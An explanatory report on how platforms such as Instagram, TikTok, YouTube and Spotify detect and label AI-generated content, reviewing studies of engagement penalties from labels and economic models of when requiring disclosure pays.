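# Why Platforms Resist Labelling AI-Generated Content, and What Changes Their Incentives

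## What does it mean for a platform to disclose AI content?

A platform discloses AI content when it tells users that AI made or altered something they are looking at or listening to. It usually does this with an AI label, a visible notice such as Instagram's "AI info" or TikTok's "Contains AI-generated media". Generative AI systems turn a short written instruction into text, pictures, music or video, and people now post a great deal of the result on social networks, streaming services and online marketplaces. The companies that run these platforms mostly do not make what they host, but they decide what appears on the screen next to it, which items their software recommends, and who gets paid.

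Platforms took up AI disclosure only recently, and unevenly. For *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collected the published policies of 40 popular social media platforms between April and June 2025. Just over two-thirds had explicit rules about AI content, and the rest relied on their general content rules.

Instagram, TikTok and YouTube earn their money mainly from advertising and Spotify mainly from subscriptions, while Etsy, the marketplace for handmade goods, takes a commission on each sale. The models overlap (YouTube also sells subscriptions, and Spotify plays advertisements to people who don't pay), but a company's main source of income affects which numbers it watches. Advertising businesses watch engagement, meaning measured activity such as views, likes, comments and watch time. Subscription businesses watch how many customers leave, and marketplaces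 watch how many sales fall through.

### Made by AI, made with AI, or fronted by AI

AI-generated content is content that a generative system produced all or most of, such as a clip made by software from one sentence. If a person made the work and AI did part of it, as when a photograph's owner removes a lamp-post with an AI brush, the content is AI-assisted. Much content falls between the two. Sekwenz (2026) argues in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* that many of the hardest questions in European labelling rules are about when content is generated or manipulated enough to need a notice. Gao and colleagues use "AI-generated content" for both kinds, so their findings also cover policies on work that people mostly made themselves.

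Some web developers have tried to standardize labels for content made partly by humans and partly by AI. The *AI Content Disclosure Community Group*, which the web's main standards body, W3C, hosts without endorsing its views, is working on a voluntary scale from entirely human-written to entirely automatic. Weekly (2026) proposed markup that would let a web page label each section separately, such as a human-written article and an AI-written sidebar. In the version that Search Engine Journal describes, "ai-assisted" covers text that a human wrote and AI edited, "ai-generated" covers AI text with human prompting or review, and "autonomous" covers text that no human oversaw.

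In 2024, Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, put an "AI info" label on real photographs that photographers had adjusted with an AI feature in Lightroom or Photoshop. According to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024), Meta changed the label that September so that it would look less like a penalty. According to a Meta help page, the label now appears on the post itself if the file carries signs that AI created it. If the signs show only that AI modified it, the information is in the "Options" menu.

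Disclosing that a performer is invented is different from disclosing that AI was used in the work itself. In September 2026 Spotify began to put an "AI Persona" badge on profiles whose artist appears to be an AI-generated person. The company said the badge is "not about how the music was made", which artists can choose to disclose through a separate feature called AI Credits. The badge would therefore apply to an invented performer whose music humans played, but not to a real singer whose song was written by software. Spotify's stated reason is that artists use AI as a tool to many different degrees, whereas it can determine whether a profile represents an actual human. That is a reasonable distinction, but Spotify's reviewers look for photorealistic invented identities, starting with artists above certain audience sizes, so an anonymous profile with a landscape for a picture would probably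 not get the badge.

Instagram makes the same distinction. According to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*, accounts built around an AI-generated person must carry a label, but human creators who only use AI tools don't need it. Facebook's equivalent is the "AI-generated Page" label, which Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in December in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*.

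### How a platform finds out

The simplest method is a creator declaration, in which the uploader states, usually by ticking a box, that AI was involved. It can cover uses that leave no trace in the file, such as a script that a chatbot wrote and a human read aloud. It fails when the uploader forgets, doesn't know the rule or would rather not say. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that Instagram concedes some creators skip the declaration. Declarations also miss whatever the platform does not ask about. Until December 2026, for example, Meta required them for realistic video and audio but not for still images.

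Platforms can also look for a provenance signal, which is machine-readable information about how a file was made. The simplest kind is metadata, the text fields stored in an image or video file. IPTC, a news-industry body that sets metadata standards, maintains a field for a picture's source, and Meta's image generator uses that field to record that the picture came from a trained model. Anyone with basic software can delete this metadata.

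Content Credentials are a sturdier kind of metadata, based on a standard from the C2PA coalition that grew out of projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. When a generator or camera saves a file, it attaches a "manifest". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the manifest as a set of statements about the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The maker's software signs the manifest cryptographically and binds it to the file. A platform that receives the file can check the signature against a list of trusted certificates and detect whether anyone has tampered with the statements.

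A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. For example, if someone points a camera with valid credentials at a fake image on a screen, the camera will produce a validly signed photograph of the fake. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) says the specification promises only that a checker can detect changes to the credentials and to certain parts of the file, and that it was not designed to establish authenticity. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) says the signature also gives assurance that the signed information is accurate, which seems too strong.

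The bigger weakness for labelling, though, is that a missing manifest proves nothing. Screenshots discard the manifest, ordinary re-encoding can too, and nearly all genuine photographs lack one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that to deter people from removing credentials, a platform would have to treat their absence as suspicious, which works only if human-made content carries them as well. In October 2023, Leica sold the first consumer camera that attached credentials to its photos, but most cameras and phones still don't.

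A generator can embed an invisible watermark in its content by slightly changing the pixels or sound in ways that people don't notice but matching software can detect. Google's version is SynthID. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), a good watermark survives more processing than C2PA metadata does and can hold a pointer back to credentials that someone has stripped off. But a platform can read a watermark only if the generator added one and the platform has the right software for that company's marks. People who run open-source models on their own computers can leave the watermark out. Running models this way also defeats the idea of having generators record which account made what, as *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) points out.

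The remaining method is a detector, software that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. A detector needs no cooperation from the uploader or the generator, so it can catch a file even after someone has removed every signal from it. But it can also miss a good fake or flag a real photograph. YouTube began using a detector in May 2026 for creators who don't declare AI use, although The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* noted that the company did not explain how it works.

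YouTube seems to trust some kinds of evidence of AI use more than others. According to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, creators who dispute the detector's result can change the label, but they cannot remove a label based on C2PA metadata marking the video as fully AI-generated or on the use of YouTube's own AI tools.

### One video on four platforms

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test from September 2026 of how these methods work in practice. The researchers asked ten popular AI tools for hyperrealistic images and videos of a person walking down the street, then posted the 17 resulting files from an empty account. They posted all 17 to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube. One of the videos came from Adobe's video generator, Firefly.

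Adobe's tool had written AI metadata into the file and attached a C2PA manifest, which a public checking tool confirmed. The file had no visible watermark or SynthID. The researchers left the upload settings at their defaults, so each platform had to detect the AI use itself.

Platforms then typically make new copies of what they receive at several sizes and qualities, and this re-encoding can destroy the manifest even when no one intends to hide anything. But a platform can read the manifest on arrival and store the result in its own database, so it can still label a copy that no longer contains the manifest. Stripping the signals therefore does not excuse a platform for failing to label the content, since it had the original.

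After 24 hours, TikTok showed an AI label on the screen and X showed nothing. Instagram and YouTube had also registered the video as AI-made, but apparently only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. For YouTube, that would conflict with its own May 2026 rule, which puts labels for photorealistic AI video in plain view.

The labels cannot be explained by TikTok simply reading C2PA credentials and X ignoring them. Instagram and X labelled a video from OpenAI that also had valid C2PA credentials, but TikTok and YouTube did not. TikTok labelled Adobe's video but not Adobe's still image. These are single uploads on a single day, so some of the pattern may be luck.

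Mismatched software is a more likely cause. IPTC, discussing a March 2026 study by the online publication Indicator, noted that Google and OpenAI used different versions of the C2PA specification, and that Pinterest could read OpenAI's but not Google's. Instagram seemed at the time to look for IPTC's metadata field but not C2PA, and LinkedIn the reverse. IPTC's managing director, Brendan Quinn, did not accept the technical excuse, saying that platforms "simply need the will to prioritize it." IPTC promotes such standards and so has an interest in their adoption, but the complaint is hard to dismiss when one large platform already reads a signal that another misses.

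When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still detect. TikTok consistently added a new signal to files it had labelled, and YouTube did so for some. Someone who saves a clip from Instagram and posts it elsewhere will often upload a file with no credentials for the next platform to read.

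### The choices behind a label

A missing label can therefore result from several separate decisions. The platform chooses whether to look for AI content and which methods to use. If it finds any, it chooses whether to tell users and how visibly. It can also offer a filter that lets people see less AI content, and let the finding affect how widely it recommends the item or whether the uploader earns money from it. Gao and colleagues found written policies of nearly all these kinds, covering labelling, AI-specific restrictions, limits on monetisation, and tools for users to control AI content in their feeds, but few platforms had all of them.

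A platform can resist, in the sense of doing less than it could, at any of these points, and outsiders can rarely see why. Technical difficulty is always a possible reason, and it is a strong one when a platform fails to spot a video whose maker removed every signal. It is a weaker explanation for failing to read intact credentials, and weaker still for placing a label where few people will see it, because a platform that has put "made with AI" in a menu has already identified the content as AI-generated. Even then, a company that is unsure of its evidence, or afraid of branding a retouched photograph as a fake, has an honest reason to be discreet, as Meta's trouble with the photographers showed.

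Visibility also depends on what a platform counts. According to its *Labeling AI Content*, Meta records a "label view" whenever the "AI info" label appears on a screen, and records clicks on the label separately. A label view can therefore be recorded without anyone noticing the label.

Platforms differ most in how they link labels to ranking, which changes what uploaders gain from honesty. YouTube says that a label alone affects neither recommendations nor eligibility to earn money. Instagram announced on 2 December 2026 that it would stop recommending realistic AI content, now including images, that lacks a label, and that adding the label would not itself reduce a post's reach. Creators it catches can restore their reach by declaring the AI or by appealing. These options matter because Instagram's systems "may not always get this right", as the company is quoted saying in *Instagram expands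 enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026).

Spotify does nearly the opposite with its AI personas. By default, it keeps them available but leaves them out of its editorial and automatic recommendations (recommendation exclusion), except for listeners who follow such artists. A creator of realistic AI video on Instagram therefore protects their reach by declaring it, while the owner of an invented singer on Spotify loses recommendations by doing so and has reason not to disclose this until Spotify's reviewers notice.

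## Do people engage less with content labelled as AI?

Creators who declare AI use may lose viewers' interest, whatever the platform's ranking rules. If users like, share or click less when they see an AI label, creators have a reason not to disclose it, as Rijsbosch and colleagues point out, and platforms that depend on advertising have a reason to make their labels inconspicuous. This is the main commercial explanation for why platforms say little about AI. Experiments on users can test whether labels put people off, but not whether that is why any company acted as it did.

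### Fewer likes on TikTok

The most direct evidence comes from Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026), an article in the *Journal of Consumer Research* that draws on TikTok's rule requiring creators to disclose AI-generated content. An earlier version, *Made with AI* (2024), compared how audiences responded to posts before and after the rule took effect. According to *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, from the marketing newsletter Science Says, the data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts. Posts that people knew were AI-made received 7 to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less combined engagement, which includes comments and shares.

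These are real likes from people who didn't know anyone was studying them. But TikTok did not assign the labels at random. Creators decide whether to comply, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Some may also have started using AI more heavily around the time of the rule and made videos that people would have liked less even without a label.

The article's eight experiments help with this problem because an experimenter can decide who sees a disclosure. Carney and colleagues preregistered them, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Disclosure lowered engagement here too. The researchers found that this was because it weakened "parasocial connection", the one-sided emotional bond that a viewer feels with a creator they have never met, and not because of doubts about quality, wariness of artificial content or a general dislike of AI. According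 to the newsletter's summary, people assumed that creators who used AI had put in 15.6% less effort, and felt 14.5% less connected to them.

If people engage less because AI content seems to take little effort, creators can do something about it. According to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*, participants who read that a creator had used Photoshop's neural filters, a tool that sounds demanding, assumed more effort than those who saw a generic AI label, and the gap in how connected they felt disappeared. Science Says advises creators to describe their work, for example by mentioning that they spent 20 minutes on a picture.

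The remedy may stop working if everyone adopts it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on crediting AI use in social media feeds, uses a distinction from signalling theory between signals that are hard to fake and signals that are reliable only while people punish liars. A sentence about 20 minutes of work is easy to fake, so viewers will probably stop believing it after reading it under enough lazy videos.

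If this explanation is right, the penalty should also depend on who is posting. A public health agency or an openly artificial influencer has less of a personal bond to lose, and the newsletter lists both as cases where the effect might not hold. Human creators with loyal followers would lose the most, and they are the people a social network has the most reason not to annoy.

### Emotional posts and retouched ones

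In *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) tested how much the amount of AI used in content affects engagement. They ran two online experiments, with 325 and 371 paid participants recruited through Prolific. Participants looked at Instagram profiles whose pictures were labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Some of the content was emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset, and some was rational, such as an explanation of a product feature.

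Both AI labels lowered engagement with the same pictures. In *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from Copenhagen Business School, Sørensen reports that emotional engagement with emotional posts was about 46 percentage points lower with the AI-generated label and about 24 points lower with the AI-enhanced one. For rational posts, the falls were about 27 and 13 points.

The pattern fits the idea that people miss the person behind the post, since the loss is greatest where a post is meant to create a personal connection and where AI did most of the work. The sizes are harder to believe as a forecast. A fall of 46 points is far larger than TikTok's 7%, and part of the reason must be the study's set-up. These participants reported their feelings and intentions on a questionnaire while looking at a profile in which the label was one of the few things to notice, whereas someone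 scrolling through TikTok may hardly notice it.

The study also varied when people learned about the AI. If participants saw an emotional picture first and learned only afterwards that AI had enhanced it, the penalty shrank by about 13 points. For fully AI-generated pictures, the delay made no difference. A platform that cared only about engagement would therefore hide the notice on AI-enhanced content and label fully generated content however it liked. Meta does something close to this by putting the notice for AI-modified posts in a menu, though the photographers' complaints are enough to explain that choice.

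In Sørensen's article, Wessel goes further and says many platforms deliberately make labels hard to see. He may be right, but his experiments tested users, so they don't show what design teams intended.

### Music that people like until they know

Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *When Music is Made by AI*, ran three studies with German-speaking participants. The first, a survey of 2,000 people in two waves in 2018 and 2021, found no clear rejection of music composed by AI. They turned to experiments in 2024, asking 425 people to rate electronic dance music and telling only some of them that AI had made it. Their summary for ProMarket, *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), reports that the disclosure did not lower ratings of songs or playlists, with or without vocals.

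The last experiment had 1,248 participants, all regular listeners of pop or electronic dance music. It separately varied whether a song was human-made or AI-generated and whether the listener knew. Listeners generally couldn't tell the difference, and those who didn't know slightly preferred the AI songs. Disclosure lowered both their wish to hear the song again and the amount they would pay for it, mostly among pop listeners. Perhaps pop fans care more about the singer as a person than dance fans do about a producer, which would match the felt-connection account, but the experiment did not test that.

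*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) describes a smaller experiment in which some participants saw the AI and human labels swapped. For calm music, 41% of participants who saw correct labels preferred the AI version, compared with 69% of those who saw no labels and 72% of those who saw swapped labels. The pattern was weaker for upbeat music, at 37%, 39% and 50% respectively. Of 34 participants who preferred the calm AI music, 32 thought a human had made it.

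In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), an AI label barely changed how much 178 people liked some music. The average rating was 2.87 with the label and 2.89 with no information. People who believed that the music came from a soundtrack rated it higher, at 3.15. The label's apparent effect therefore depends on whether it is compared with no information or with a label that suggests a human composer.

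Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* covers two studies by Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes, with 399 American participants in all. In the second, they labelled eight instrumental pieces "Composer: Human" or "Composer: AI", sometimes falsely. People imagined fewer and less engaging stories while listening to the pieces with the AI label, even when a human had written them. That is a loss to listeners, but a streaming service earns the same subscription fee however engaged they are.

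In these experiments, some listeners said they would be less likely to replay or pay for a song labelled as AI. None of the experiments recorded what people played on a streaming service, so they leave open how often someone playing music in the background would skip such a song.

### Clicks and pledges

The evidence is better for advertisements, because researchers can count clicks. NYU's Stern School of Business summarises a study in which ads made entirely by generative AI had a click-through rate (the share of viewers who click) up to 19% higher than ads by human experts. Telling consumers about the AI cut the rate by 31.5%. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* adds that this figure comes from a field test in which the ads were labelled "AI-generated" or "AI-edited". If the two percentages can be combined, an AI ad with the full 19% advantage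 would have a click-through rate about 18% lower than the human-made ad's once it was labelled.

*AI Disguise* did not study labels, but its results point the same way. The study, done with a company that places display ads, analysed more than 16 billion ad impressions and 116 million clicks. Ads with AI-generated images did better than ads with human-made images, but only if the AI images did not look like AI. A label would tell viewers that those images were AI-generated, so it could remove their advantage.

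In August 2023, Kickstarter, where people pledge money to projects that do not exist yet, began to require creators to explain how they use AI. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) studied 35,832 projects using a difference-in-differences design, which compared the change in funding for AI-related projects after the rule with the change for all other projects over the same period. Relative to the other projects, the money raised by AI-related projects fell by 39.8% and their number of backers fell by 23.9%. The two groups had followed similar trends in the months before the rule.

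The 39.8% fall may overstate the effect of disclosure for two reasons. First, Wang and Liang counted a project as AI-related if its title or description contained any of a long list of keywords, from "neural network" to "ChatGPT". About 15% of projects in the whole sample qualified, but only 6% of projects after August 2023 disclosed AI use. Much of the group probably carried no disclosure, so some of the fall may reflect backers losing interest in AI projects generally during a year when AI was constantly in the news. Second, backers who abandon an AI project may fund a non-AI one instead, which would raise the comparison group and widen the gap without costing Kickstarter anything overall.

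The penalty also depended on what creators disclosed. Among projects after the rule, it was larger where AI produced most of the output or the disclosure was overly enthusiastic, and smaller where the disclosure was specific and sounded sincere. In four follow-up experiments, Wang and Liang traced these differences to how competent the creator seemed to potential backers and whether they thought the creator was "AI washing", or presenting AI use deceptively. A specific account of the work improved both judgments. This resembles the TikTok finding, although Kickstarter backers were judging whether they would ever receive the product, while TikTok viewers were judging a person.

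Kickstarter, which takes a cut of what successful projects raise, introduced the rule anyway. So an expected loss on labelled items doesn't always stop a platform from asking for disclosure.

### Labels that nobody notices

A label can only change behaviour if people take it in, and often they don't. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, a University of Warwick working paper, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. Some saw the original agency photograph and others a close AI imitation, with or without a line stating the picture's source. Participants then chose whether to sign up for the site's newsletter.

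| Picture | Source line | Signed up | Thought the picture was AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | No | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Real photograph | Yes | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image | No | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image | Yes | 37.2% | 51.6% |

Sign-ups hardly changed. The last column shows that nearly half the people who saw a real photograph with no credit thought it was AI-generated, and nearly half of those who saw a clearly labelled AI image thought it was not.

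Adena and colleagues then split the participants by whether they had identified the picture correctly. The AI image raised sign-ups by about 10 percentage points among people who got it wrong and lowered them by about the same amount among people who got it right. They conclude from this that AI images help a news outlet while they go unnoticed and hurt it once readers recognise them.

Both 10-point differences reflect the same finding, that people who thought the picture was AI signed up less, whichever picture they saw. Among people who identified their picture correctly, those shown the real photograph believed it was real and those shown the AI image believed it was AI. Among people who got it wrong, these beliefs were reversed, so the comparison runs the other way.

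The experiment did not assign those beliefs at random, and it asked about them only after the sign-up decision. A reader who already distrusted the outlet might both refuse the newsletter and suspect the photograph. When the researchers used only the differences in belief caused by the random labels, the estimated effect on sign-ups was still negative but too imprecise to rely on. The same analysis still found an effect on the outlet's perceived quality.

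Even so, recognising AI could make people less likely to sign up without a label having a visible effect on average, as long as few people notice the label. Labelling the AI image raised the share of people who recognised it from 45.8% to 51.6%, or about 6 points. If recognition reduces sign-ups by 10 points, the label should reduce them by about 0.6 of a point, and the study could only rule out average effects larger than 5.5 to 7.8 points. Wessel cites Meta's own figures as showing that only around 0.006% of users on its platforms engaged with AI labels.

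### Why some studies find no drop

Several other studies find no change in engagement. In one of these, an experiment with 911 people presented at a 2025 conference on human-computer interaction, Dilrukshi Gamage and colleagues compared ten label designs. All ten made participants believe that AI had made or edited the content, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a later user study of labels on images. But Sherlock Communications reports that the labels did not significantly change whether people would like, comment or share. *Unspectacular Feed* reviews research on misleading posts in which stating only that the content came from AI had little effect on intentions to engage, while warning that it might mislead did more to discourage sharing.

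These participants were judging isolated posts from strangers. If labels work mainly by weakening a viewer's bond with a creator, they would have little effect on such posts. That would explain why similar labels matter more on TikTok, where people follow particular accounts, but no one seems to have tested this directly by putting the same label on posts from strangers and from favourite creators.

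The results also depend on what AI labels are compared with. Seeger and colleagues, like Wu and Holmes, compared them with labels saying that a person had made the content. Platforms rarely certify human work, so their users mostly compare labelled posts with unlabelled ones, some of which they may already suspect are AI-generated. The soundtrack experiment shows how much this can change the result. Studies that compare "AI" labels with "human" labels probably exaggerate what a platform would lose by labelling AI content.

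Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed 105 students AI images with short, medium or long labels and found no difference in engagement intentions. They suggest that platforms can use detailed labels without losing engagement. But every AI image in the study had a label, so the study could not test whether people engage less with labelled AI images than with unlabelled ones.

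*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) audited TikTok in June 2025 and found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos. The audit compared different videos, though, and viewers may have recognised some of the unlabelled ones as AI-generated anyway. Likes also vary so much between videos that an audit would need a very large sample to detect a 7% difference.

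People's stated views can also overstate what they will do. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story by GPT-4. Half learned that ChatGPT had written it, and the other half believed it was by the novelist Jason Brown. Participants were then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus, and how many minutes of typing work, they would give up to read the ending, and they knew the offer was real. Those who knew about the AI rated the writing clearly lower, by 0.28 standard deviations, but the money they offered differed by only 1.1% and the work by 1.7%. Even the roughly 37% who said they would pay more for human writing didn't do so. Participants had already read half the story, so the result may not apply to the choice to start reading, which largely determines engagement on a social feed.

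The penalty appears in real behaviour as well as in questionnaires, since TikTok likes and ad clicks both fell. At least one questionnaire study, though, found the opposite of a penalty. Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes an experiment in which 479 people on a Chinese survey platform saw a screenshot of a TikTok product video, half of them with a headline saying that AI had generated it. The disclosure raised their stated willingness to engage but lowered their opinion of the video's quality. The researchers attribute the increase to novelty, in which case it should fade as AI videos become ordinary.

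Some of the remaining variation comes from how labels are worded. Gong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of AI content labeling*, tested clear and ambiguous labels on 760 people in simulated versions of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili, and found that ambiguous labels made people more inclined to avoid the content. The four studies in *More Than Saying “It's AI”* (2026) found that ads seemed more credible and left a better impression when they clearly explained what AI had done. A vague label such as "AI info" may therefore be a poor choice even for a company that wants to protect engagement.

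### From one post to a whole platform

These results are all about single items, but a platform's managers care about total engagement, which can stay the same while every labelled item does worse. If someone scrolls past a labelled video, the app plays another one, which may carry just as many advertisements. If a tenth of all posts carried labels and each lost 7% of its likes, total likes would fall by 0.7%, or by less if viewers gave some of those likes to other posts. The creator of a labelled post would still lose the full 7% on that post, so creators have a stronger reason than platforms to avoid labels.

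Likes are also a rough guide to income. Advertising revenue depends more on how long people stay, and none of these studies measured total time on a platform, cancelled subscriptions or revenue. Most were also too short to detect slower effects. Over time, users might stop reacting to labels, leave because labels reveal how much of their feed is artificial, or stay longer because they trust unlabelled posts. Unlabelled AI content may also be good for business. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports this association on LinkedIn, where one estimate attributes more than 40% of long posts to AI. The finding is a correlation, and people who write with AI may differ from those who don't in many other ways.

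A platform could answer the question by showing labels to one random group of users and hiding them from another for several months, then comparing how much time each group spends on the platform and how much advertising it sees. Internet companies run similar trials on much smaller design changes, so some may already know the answer. Outsiders can be most confident of a direct cost to the platform when the labelled content is an advertisement, because on many ad systems the platform earns money only when someone clicks.

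## When does labelling pay for a platform?

An argument from economics suggests why a platform may choose to show labels even if they reduce engagement. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that sellers will reveal what they are selling without being forced to. A seller whose product is better than buyers expect gains by proving it, and buyers then become suspicious of sellers who prove nothing.

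Suppose five musicians each release a song, and a person did 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the work. Listeners value each song by how much human work they expect it to contain. If all five musicians keep quiet, listeners expect the average, 50%. The makers of the 100% and 75% songs therefore do better by proving what they did. The remaining songs now average 25%, so the maker of the 50% song does the same. That lowers the average to 12.5%, and the maker of the 25% song follows. Only the maker of the fully AI-generated song stays quiet, so listeners know what it is.

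Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI content, nobody would need AI labels, because people would assume that anything without proof of human work was AI-generated.

### Why unravelling fails for AI content

The argument requires proof that is easy to give and hard to fake. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. A buyer can check fuel costs. A musician would find it much harder to prove that no software wrote the melody, and anyone can type "no AI used" under a song.

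Watermarks don't solve this, because they mark AI output, and a file without one could have come from anywhere. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) adds that researchers have forged watermarks onto human work, and that a watermark cannot record how much a person contributed, which the musicians with the 75% and 50% songs would need to prove.

Text may be an exception. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that the commercial detector Pangram had error rates near zero, while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text as AI-generated. A writer whose readers trusted a good detector could come fairly close to proving that a person wrote the text.

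*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) argues that a check is worthwhile when its reliability multiplied by the value of knowing the answer is at least its cost. If a check is half as informative as a perfect one and the right answer is worth two cents, the check pays only if it costs a cent or less. Lawyers check AI-drafted briefs because courts have punished those who filed invented citations, which makes the right answer valuable. A video platform that earns the same from a minute of AI video as from a minute of human video gains almost nothing from knowing which is which, so even a very cheap check may not pay.

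If nobody checks how work was made, every piece earns the average value. Suppose that work based on years of practice is worth 10 to its audience and costs 7 to make, while quick AI work is worth 4 and costs almost nothing. With equal numbers of each, the average is 7 and the skilled creators break even. Once AI work makes up more than half, they lose money on every piece. Some leave, which lowers the average and drives out others. This is the reverse of unravelling, because the makers of AI work now benefit from not disclosing how they made it.

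Cao describes rewards on content platforms as "source-blind", because watch time, clicks and shares earn the same however the content was made. Cao's evidence includes YouTube's policy of not penalising labelled videos. Some platforms have since partly moved away from this, including Spotify in its treatment of AI personas and Instagram in its December 2026 rule on undeclared AI content. But neither company pays more for human work as such.

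Unravelling also needs an audience that treats silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts. But many of the players receiving the information were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses. People scrolling through a feed rarely get such feedback, because nobody tells them afterwards which posts came from AI.

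Creators also have many reasons for not disclosing AI use. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reports that few writers volunteer that they used AI, and cites research showing that people are less likely to credit an AI's contribution than a human collaborator's. Some writers hide their AI use on purpose, but many policies also give too little guidance on how to disclose it. A reader who treated every unlabelled post as AI-generated would often be wrong.

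Voluntary disclosure alone is therefore unlikely to separate human work from AI work. A platform can require declarations and punish people who conceal AI use, but it has to decide whether doing so would make it more money.

### The creator's three options

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a mathematical model of this decision in which a platform hosts many creators, who each make one item. The money an item earns depends on its engagement, and the platform keeps a share *r* as commission.

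A human-made item has quality 1 and costs *c* to make. An AI item has quality *v*, which can be higher or lower than 1, and costs only *δc*, where *δ* is a fraction. Viewers who see an AI label value the item at only a fraction *f* of its quality. Across creators, *f* is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A poet whose readers hate AI might have an *f* of 0.1, while someone who makes background wallpapers might have 0.9.

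The platform's detector spots AI items with probability *β*. If the platform only uses the detector, creators choose between working by hand and using AI. If it also requires declarations, they have three options, which pay:

- **Work by hand:** (1 − r) − c
- **Use AI and declare it:** (1 − r) × fv − δc
- **Use AI and conceal it:** (1 − r) × [β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

A creator who conceals AI use gets the full value *v* if the detector misses the item. If the detector catches it, viewers discount the item once for being AI-generated and again, by the trust factor *k*, for the deception, and the platform imposes a penalty *p*. The penalty stands for anything that costs the creator money, such as lower ranking or lost advertising income.

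Suppose that the commission is 0.3, human work costs 0.5, AI halves that cost, the detector is right 60% of the time, and *k* is 0.8. Suppose also that AI quality is 1.1, slightly above human quality. A creator who works by hand then earns 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

A creator whose viewers halve the value of anything with an AI label would earn 0.135 by declaring AI use, which is less than by working by hand. Concealing it would earn 0.243 without a penalty, so the creator would conceal it. A penalty of 0.18 would cut that to about 0.17, and the creator would go back to working by hand.

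Repeating this comparison for every value of *f* gives the cutoffs at which creators' choices change. If the platform only uses its detector, creators with an *f* below 0.31 work by hand and the rest use AI. If it requires declarations but sets no penalty, those below 0.38 work by hand, those between 0.38 and 0.77 conceal their AI use, and those above 0.77 declare it. A penalty of about 0.18, or 18% of what a human-made item earns, eliminates concealment. Creators below 0.58 then work by hand, and those above it declare.

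### The platform's choice

The platform picks whichever arrangement brings in the most commission, and chooses the penalty too. The results for three levels of AI quality, with the other numbers unchanged, are:

| AI quality | Human-made share, detector only | Human-made share, declarations required | AI users who conceal when declarations are required | Profit, detector only | Profit, declarations required |
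|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 86% | 92% | None | 0.287 | 0.292 |
| 1.1 | 31% | 58% | None | 0.273 | 0.284 |
| 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 77% | 0.420 | 0.392 |

With no AI, the platform would earn 0.300. At a quality of 1.1, AI makes better content than people do, but the platform still earns less than it would without AI. A creator will switch to AI even if engagement falls from 1 to 0.64, because the money saved on production makes up for the lost income. The platform receives 30% of the engagement and none of the saving, so it loses income when engagement falls.

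Requiring declarations pushes some of these creators back to working by hand, which raises total engagement by 0.074. Work by creators who keep using AI now always carries a label, which lowers engagement by 0.038. The platform gets 30% of the difference, or about 0.011.

Labelling therefore benefits the platform in this model because it discourages AI use. If the penalty stops all concealment, requiring declarations has the same effect as a perfect detector. At qualities of 0.7 and 1.1, the requirement removes 40% of the platform's loss from AI, which is the share of AI content that the detector missed.

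At a quality of 2, AI content is so good that every creator uses it whatever the labelling rule. Labels no longer lead any creators to return to human work, so they only reduce engagement. The platform does best by not requiring declarations. If it had to require them, it would set the penalty at zero and let 77% of creators conceal their AI use.

The penalty matters at lower qualities too. At a quality of 1.1, a platform that requires declarations without a penalty earns only 0.269, which is less than it would earn by using the detector alone. Many creators would conceal their AI use, and viewers would punish those who were caught.

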